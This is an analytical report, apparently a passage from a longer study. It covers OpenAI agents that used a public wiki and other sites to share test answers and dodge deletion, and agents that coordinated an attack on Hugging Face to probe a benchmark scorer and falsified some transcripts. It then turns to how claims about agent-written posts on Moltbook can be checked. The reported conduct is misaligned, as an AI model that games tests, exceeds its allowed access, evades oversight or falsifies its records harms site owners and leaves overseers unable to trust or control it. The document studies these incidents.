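Other investigators soon found similar messages elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who began searching within hours of the report. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters article *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six individuals or groups. One had counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group had counted 23. The lists overlap, so the totals can't be added. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed there were more than ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim.

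Investigators usually matched a new site to DseWiki through identical strings of data, similar usernames or the same obscure question, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A long string that appears on two unrelated sites at about the same time is good evidence of a common source. A shared question is much weaker evidence, because a student in Iowa might look up the same figures.

Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and posted more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about an Iowa cancer task. It also says agents requested one Vanderbilt University address tens of thousands of times, which left their queries in a public log.

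In late September, Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reported that OpenAI had admitted its agents sent training and evaluation data to outside services when they should not have. In 53 cases, the data included images from ChatGPT users. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed edits on its test pages to OpenAI's agents, according to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*. The foundation also reported what it considers potentially malicious changes to a citation tool's settings.

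| Place | Reported activity | How well confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | More than 15,000 edits | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, but not the details |
| Image-hosting services | 53 cases involving users' images | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Wikipedia and other Wikimedia sites | Edits to test pages and to a tool's settings | The Wikimedia Foundation blames OpenAI's agents; OpenAI says it is analysing the activity with the foundation |
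| University of Toronto link shortener | Traces of the agents | Investigators' finding; the university said it was looking into it |
| Vanderbilt University link shortener | Tens of thousands of requests | Investigators' finding; the university did not reply to Reuters |
| Chemistry wiki | Close to 30 edits | Investigators' finding; the owner did not reply to Reuters |
| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages | Investigators' finding |

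The image uploads and the Wikimedia edits show agents writing where they shouldn't have, which supports the claim that OpenAI's restrictions on writing didn't always work. Neither report describes the uploads or edits as messages to other agents, so they don't add to the evidence of cooperation.

### What the agents' reasoning showed about Hugging Face

Outsiders have only the posts and some server logs from the wikis. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after coordinating on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. That incident shows how much more outsiders could learn with access to chains of thought, the intermediate text that models write before they act.

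Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

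The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared system and began writing to them. A mistake in the AISI runs also made some tasks look impossible within the rules.

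The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test had already worked out how to produce the flags they had to submit, METR found. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked the company mainly to find out how that scorer worked. Willison calls this belief a "collective superstition". As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

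Some of this was visible in the messages, where agents warned one another about the scorer. Such working messages may well be more reliable than a Moltbook post, because the writer needs other agents to act on them. The transcripts also showed why individual agents joined in. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway, which is hard to establish from a message that contains only instructions for the next step.

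A chain of thought can still leave out what influenced the model, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

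Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable reading of the DseWiki agents' reasoning. Without one, we can't tell whether those agents knew a volunteer was deleting their pages, or whether they thought any edit the wiki accepted must be allowed. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* mentions tools the agents built to measure when they were being shut down. In a timed task, the shutdown is the deadline, so an agent has an ordinary reason to want to know when it will come, even though building such tools could look like fear of death.

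### Why would an agent help the others?

The simplest explanation of the wiki is that pooling answers helped agents complete their tasks. This fits the known messages well, which are about upcoming questions, data sources and keeping useful pages online. Several agents also had the same questions.

Pooling answers gives an agent a clearer reason to read the wiki than to write on it, since copying an answer saves the agent time, while posting one takes time and benefits others. Some agents may have written notes for their own later rounds, which others then found. Others had to write to ask for help. But METR found that some agents on the Hugging Face board risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so at least in that case, the agents can't have been acting only to raise their own scores.

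Training may explain the rest. The LessWrong user expertium quotes a report of a debriefing in which OpenAI described agents leaving messages in an internal software repository during training. The messages began as simple requests for help and grew into a board where agents shared discoveries and assigned work. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns higher scores. If agents that used such a board did better and nobody noticed why, later versions of the model would be more likely to look for one. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) similarly guesses that training had taught the agents where to look.

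Mowshowitz sees a trace of this in the letters "zz", which begin some of the messages on the Hugging Face board. On DseWiki, the "ZZZ" in the backup page's name was meant to delay its deletion, because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. If agents were still using the prefix weeks later on another system, they may have learned it. But a name beginning with "zz" also goes to the end of any alphabetical list, where other agents can easily find it, so agents could have come up with the prefix independently on each system.

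OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the DseWiki runs were training or only testing. A test doesn't change the model, so if these were tests, agents can't have acquired the habit of leaving messages there. OpenAI could investigate by giving the same lookup task to versions of the model saved at different stages of training and counting how often each tries to leave a message.

The agents didn't need to agree on a meeting place in advance. noze describes the wiki as "a focal point, not a consciousness". A focal point is a choice that people converge on without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the main clock. Copies of one model should be unusually good at this because they tend to make the same guess. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers found the boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for them if it went rogue. Their success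 suggests that the agents' choice of site was predictable.

Others see the agents' use of the wiki as collusion against the developer's intentions. The evidence for this is strong if collusion means cooperating in ways OpenAI had tried to prevent. The agents wrote when they were supposed only to read, shared answers to a test, and discussed how to avoid detection.

There is much less evidence that opposing OpenAI was an aim in itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals. That is a reasonable concern about the future, but the messages Reuters quotes are about keeping a page of wage data available. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI has reported a more openly defiant text from another case, in which an unreleased model in training wrote instructions telling an agent "You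 do not answer to corporations or governments". No similar text has come to light from DseWiki.

These explanations can all be true at once. Agents may have pooled answers to finish their tasks, done so readily because of their training, and broken OpenAI's rules in the process. What to change depends on the main cause. If it was the task design, giving each agent different questions would remove most of the reason to share. But if training had created a general habit, agents would keep looking for message boards even in tasks where sharing brings them nothing.

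### What "swarm" and "collude" add

Most reports called the agents a swarm. The word fits their number, but it also suggests that they acted together with a common purpose. DseWiki had fewer than five edits per name over several weeks, so it may have been closer to a notebook that thousands of visitors used in turn. Determining which description is more accurate would require knowing how many agents were active at once and how often they answered one another.

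METR did find organisation among the agents on the Hugging Face board, and "swarm", if anything, understates it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed work on. The investigators sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from that agent, directly or through others. Agents also developed conventions for vetoing or stopping work.

"Collude" implies that the participants communicate, benefit at someone else's expense, and know they shouldn't. The posts on DseWiki establish that the agents communicated. They also make it clear enough that the agents benefited at others' expense, since shared answers spoil OpenAI's test and a volunteer spent hours cleaning up. Messages about hiding are decent evidence that the agents knew they shouldn't be doing this, but an agent can also copy an evasive phrase or technique from the page it is reading.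 Without the chains of thought, we can't tell how many of the 3,103 names belonged to agents that understood they were breaking a rule.

Thousands of agents left one another test answers on a wiki they weren't supposed to edit, and made backup copies when the moderator deleted them. This description is more informative than "A swarm of rogue agents colluded on a hijacked wiki," and just as worrying. It also leaves open what the agents understood.

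The word "hijacked" has a similar problem, because the moderator never lost control of DseWiki, although he was falling behind in cleaning it up. Reuters used the word on 4 September, but five days later described the activity on the other sites as falling short of hacking and "in some ways closer to spam". Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, considered the attempts to tamper with DseWiki itself to be attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

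Moltbook had far more agents than DseWiki, and its instructions encouraged them to socialise, but they seldom held a conversation. The agents on DseWiki had no known instruction to cooperate, yet they found one another and exchanged useful information. The obvious difference is that the DseWiki agents had the same problem to solve. The models and software also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a shared task may do more to connect agents than a forum built for that purpose.

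### Why OpenAI didn't disclose it

OpenAI later said it had kept quiet about the wiki activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV. A spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that incident.

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up. He argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, left it out of its technical report of 26 August, and did not mention it on 31 August when answering a letter from Congress that asked about such events. The period that OpenAI allowed METR to examine began on 26 June, four days after the wiki activity died down. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that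 its legal team discouraged an investigation.

The choice of dates is weak evidence of concealment, since any inquiry into a July attack needs a start date. The reply to Congress is more serious if the question was as clear as Mowshowitz thinks. OpenAI's claim that the behaviour resembled earlier reports is plausible for late August, because by then it had already described agents leaving messages during training. The claim is less convincing for June, before the Hugging Face attack.

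Neither of OpenAI's reasons explains why it didn't tell the people affected. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that the company had not been in touch. By then, the moderator had spent hours cleaning up. Leitner doesn't blame the agents, and thinks responsibility lies "with the people and organizations behind" them.

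Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. That is hard to assess. OpenAI could have used what it knew to isolate its agents better without telling anyone. Disclosure would have helped mainly by bringing outside pressure to isolate them better, and that pressure would have had less than three weeks to take effect.

No rule clearly required OpenAI to make the incident public. Constantin notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not this kind. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which models used a software repository as a message board, and another in which agents shared files through a public hosting site although their task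 allowed only local files. The earliest case dated from October 2025, almost a year before the public heard of it.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and investigators decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. If the framework had existed in June and counting had started on the 22nd, the longer target would have fallen around 8 July, the day agents set up the board they used against Hugging Face. But thousands of edits on a stranger's wiki would probably have been classed as a complex case, because that category covers cases that may require telling an outside party. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

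## How can a report about an agent's behaviour be checked?

OpenAI could check its own records to determine who ran the wiki agents, but most people who read about an agent have only a screenshot, a news story or a database entry. Any of these can be wrong, which is a separate problem from working out what the agent's operator did.

### Three reports that went wrong

At the end of January 2026, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI*, he found that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that doesn't exist. 9to5Mac calls the posts fake, but that word clearly fits only the third, since a post by a marketer's agent was still on the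 forum, even if it may be an advertisement. According to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart thought that humans seemed to have written, or at least directed, some viral posts.

Two weeks later, Ars Technica published a story about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. It quoted Shambaugh's blog as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", which he never wrote. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for the original text.

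Ars Technica removed the whole article the same day, so its link led to an error page. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because some readers had already concluded that the story itself was false. His post, which is in the AI Incident Database, still treats the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew who had made the mistake and could press them to correct it, which nobody could do with MJ Rathbun's operator.

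The third error is still easy to find. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are labelled as AI-generated. One summary, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, dates the DseWiki case to spring 2024, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, dates its start to May 2023. The agents' first known attempt to edit the wiki was in May 2026. Both summaries have the right season, so the model may have added the wrong year to a date given in an article only as "May" or "this spring".

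The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date and merges the wiki case with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the wiki case three times, and a chart of incidents by year would show agents evading detection together three years too early.

Schneier largely agrees with the researcher Juergen Nittner II's theory that once fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, people will rationally stop trusting anything online. These three errors are a modest argument against it, because anyone could have caught them by searching the forum, reading Shambaugh's blog or looking up the dates of the wiki edits. But these checks show only what someone posted and when, and finding out why an agent posted it takes more work.

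### Seven checks and what each can rule out

The checks below run from whether there was a post to whether an agent would write it again. The last column refers to the four possible origins of a post: human-written, prompted, scaffolded (suggested by the agent's files or the platform) and agent-initiated.

| Check | Who can perform it | How it can be faked | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post exists in an archive | Anyone, if somebody saved a copy in time | A stranger alters the post before the archive copies it | An invented screenshot, but none of the four origins |
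| The account belongs to an agent | The platform, in part | A person uses the agent's key | None |
| The operator is known | The platform, or an operator who comes forward | A spare social media account, or an impostor | None, but it gives investigators somebody to question |
| Activity records fit the story | Anyone, where the records are public | A script or a timer | A person typing everything by hand, but not a single order or a single hand-typed post |
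| The configuration is published and matches | Anyone, once the operator publishes it | The operator edits or omits files | Scaffolded, if the files are complete and the platform's instructions are also irrelevant |
| Logs or chain of thought are open to outsiders | Investigators whom the operator or model provider admits | The operator deletes messages or limits the dates | Human-written and prompted, if the logs are complete |
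| The behaviour recurs in a controlled rerun | Anyone with the model, the files and the original input | The tester picks a favourable starting point or hides failed runs | None for the original post, but it refutes the claim that the model needs an order |

An investigator can also use the fifth and sixth checks to rule out that the agent initiated the post. One line in a persona file suggesting the subject, or one message from the operator ordering the post, is enough.

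Finding a post is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because the author or a moderator may have deleted a missing post, and only a copy made at the time could show that it existed. A genuine page can still contain false figures, which an archive would preserve. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and received 316,416 upvotes, the most in the site's history. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that the forum had that many agents and concluded that Shellraiser's operator had found a way to inflate the votes.

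### Tweets, puzzles and keys

Moltbook originally checked identity by having an agent's owner claim the agent with a tweet. The agent sends the site a name and description, and gets back a secret key, a claim link and a short code such as "reef-X4B2". It passes the link to its owner. In the copy of the instructions on Playbooks, the owner then posts a verification tweet and the account becomes active. The copy on skills.cat adds an email check before the tweet, so that the owner can log in and manage the account later.

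Neither version tests whether software is doing the posting, because a person can run the registration command too. The tweet only links the forum account to an account on X, and even that link can be misleading. A Moltbook account called Grok, after the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published a tender post about Musk and carried a valid verification from the real Grok's account on X. Someone later admitted to arranging this through an "exploit". Alexander suggests that publicly asking Grok to say it was verifying its Moltbook account may have been enough.

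In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and keep people out. Before a post appears, the account has to solve a short arithmetic problem about lobsters, with erratic capitals and stray punctuation, within a time limit. The PyPI page for *moltbook-verify*, a program that solves these puzzles, gives an example in which one claw has a force of twenty-three newtons, the other has five, and the lobster "multiplies" them, so the answer is 115.

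The program's author writes that any person can solve the puzzle in seconds, while small language models fail. If that's right, the test can admit a person and turn away an agent. The author also claims that most OpenClaw agents use such small models, which is doubtful because the models OpenClaw lists as defaults are much larger. A more basic problem, as the program shows, is that a person can write a post by hand and have software solve the puzzle. In a review of a different reverse CAPTCHA, ClawHub warns that users may trust a pass too much and unfairly distrust a failure.

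On some newer boards, the agent creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one. It signs each request with the private key, and the board checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the sender held the private key and that nobody changed the request on the way.

In *Bulletin*, Harper describes a board that stores only agents' public keys, so a stranger who obtained its database could not use anything in it to sign posts. This is an improvement on early Moltbook, where a stranger who found the database could take any agent's secret key and post under its name.

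Bulletin also requires a solution to a "20 bit" computing puzzle for each new key. Finding one takes about a million guesses on average (2 to the power of 20), which an ordinary computer can make in seconds. Even at ten seconds per puzzle, one person could create a thousand identities in under three hours, and Harper concedes that the puzzle won't stop a well-funded adversary.

Harper also states that the board cannot tell whether a person or a program holds a key. Elsewhere the page says that a live view of the board "proves that agents posted", but if people can register on the same terms, it proves only that somebody with a key posted. The forum 1F916 has the same problem. The writer Howard Rheingold, in a post on the social network Mastodon (Rheingold (2026)), quotes its front page, which says that "the key is the citizen" and that nothing stops human visitors from posting by hand.

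### Why a key can't show who chose the words

A valid signature is compatible with every origin in the table, because it is calculated from the text and the key and doesn't involve any message the operator sent. Suppose three paragraphs arguing that agents need their own language carry an agent's valid signature. The agent may have written them after its operator messaged it, "argue that we need our own language", or after a timer woke it, with no such message. The operator may also have typed them and signed them with the agent's key.

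The company that supplies the model receives the input and produces the output, so it could in principle sign a record of both. Readers could then see whether the input contained an order, if the operator agreed to publish the record. Switching between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would split the record between companies. An operator who runs an open model at home has no outside provider to keep one.

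Shambaugh's proposal for linking agents to their operators has a different aim. It would help a victim who wants the agent stopped, but a named operator can still deny having ordered a post. The proposal would also have to specify what an identifier refers to. Shambaugh describes the agent as editable and endlessly duplicable, so an account could keep the same identifier while its persona file, model or both changed.

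He also devised a test for anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun. They had to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. An impostor with no influence over the account would fail. But the test has the same weakness as the Grok verification, because a stranger might get the agent to post the key just by asking.

### Records, files and reruns

Public activity records can show that software runs an account, as MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity did. They are less useful for working out when the operator was awake. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it was in response to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly showed when Americans were online.

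The main worry about a published persona file is that the operator changed it after the event. An operator can easily address this in advance by publicly posting a cryptographic hash of the file every day. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but after an incident the operator can release the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that this version existed when the hash was posted. This wouldn't prove that the agent had loaded the file, and a dishonest operator could prepare two files and publish hashes of both. The session logs would be needed to establish which one the agent had read.

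Logs are the best evidence about a single post, but they are usually stored on the operator's machine as plain text that the operator can edit. It helps to have a second copy that the operator doesn't control, such as the model provider's records. Investigators may also get only partial access, as when OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Investigators who rerun an agent's visit don't have to trust the operator's denial, and Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident show how much reruns can add. Reruns are harder to interpret when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent calls for a secret language on one visit in a thousand. A forum with 15,000 visits a day would get about 15 such posts daily, and one of them might go viral. But an investigator who reran a visit 20 times would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no such post, and would need about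 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Twenty reruns without such a post are therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the original.

### Were agents planning a private language?

The claim that agents were planning their own language came from several posts that readers tended to treat as one. Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, quotes a post that began "Should we create our own language that only [AI] agents can understand?" Another post was about why agents communicate in English at all, and a third was a call for "private spaces" away from humans. A private space needs only encryption, so the third post isn't evidence of a plan for a language.

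Stewart could not find the post from one of his three screenshots on the site. Brown identifies it as the post proposing private communication, and writes that it "may have never existed". The "may" is sensible, because the post could have been deleted. Her identification is also hard to follow, because she describes the proposal of an agent-only language in almost the same words. Platformer had described that proposal as other agents' reaction to the complaint that humans were screenshotting them. If the missing post is that proposal, nobody can now check Platformer's account against the forum.

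The other two screenshots led to real accounts, but that doesn't show that agents wrote the posts. The posts date from when Moltbook's database was open, so a stranger could have written them.

Checking who operated the accounts revealed the most. Stewart connected the two accounts to people marketing messaging apps, and Brown reports that one of the accounts belonged to the bot that had suggested a new language. Having owners claim their agents by tweet did nothing to keep people out of Moltbook, but it let investigators link an agent to a person on X.

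A commercial motive makes it more likely that an operator told an agent to post something, but doesn't prove it. An agent that has spent weeks helping to build a messaging app will have many notes about the app, and might promote it without being told to. Alexander makes a similar point about an agent called Otto, which advertised a product linked to its operator. He thinks that, at best, Otto was an AI promoting the project it had been used on. The operator of an agent that proposed an agent-only language denied prompting the question, but someone selling an app for agents would gain more from a story about independent agents than from admitting to an advertisement.

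Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as saying that a human pretending to be a bot wrote the post calling for private spaces, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had shared. The article gives no evidence for this and doesn't name the account. The post's line about "whoever's watching the feed" resembles the language of eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging. If the post came from that account, the magazine's claim conflicts with Alexander's view that an overly loyal agent was the more likely explanation. The operator's logs could show whether a human or the agent wrote it.

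The correction also became broader as people repeated it. The magazine's statement was about one post, but Business Today's headline extends it to "viral posts", and an executive quoted in the article said that "posts on Moltbook were fake". Schneier quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that develops agent systems, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of setting up an agent, but not of visits that a timer starts.

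Activity records add very little here. The earliest account Li found discussing secret languages had posted too rarely for its timing to be classified. Complex reports that Li found many humans writing in the character of their agents, but a study of posting times cannot show this.

Neither Stewart's statement nor Brown's article includes a persona file, a log or a rerun for the remaining checks. A rerun would be the easiest to supply. Fortune suggests that agents ask for private channels because people on sites such as Reddit often ask to move to direct messages. Researchers could test this by showing agents with default files a page of posts about humans taking screenshots, and counting how many agents ask for privacy or propose a language.

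The two surviving posts came from the accounts of agents whose operators had something to sell. The reports don't include the messages that would show whether the operators wrote the posts, ordered them or only influenced them through ordinary work. None of the reports describes any agent going on to use a private language.
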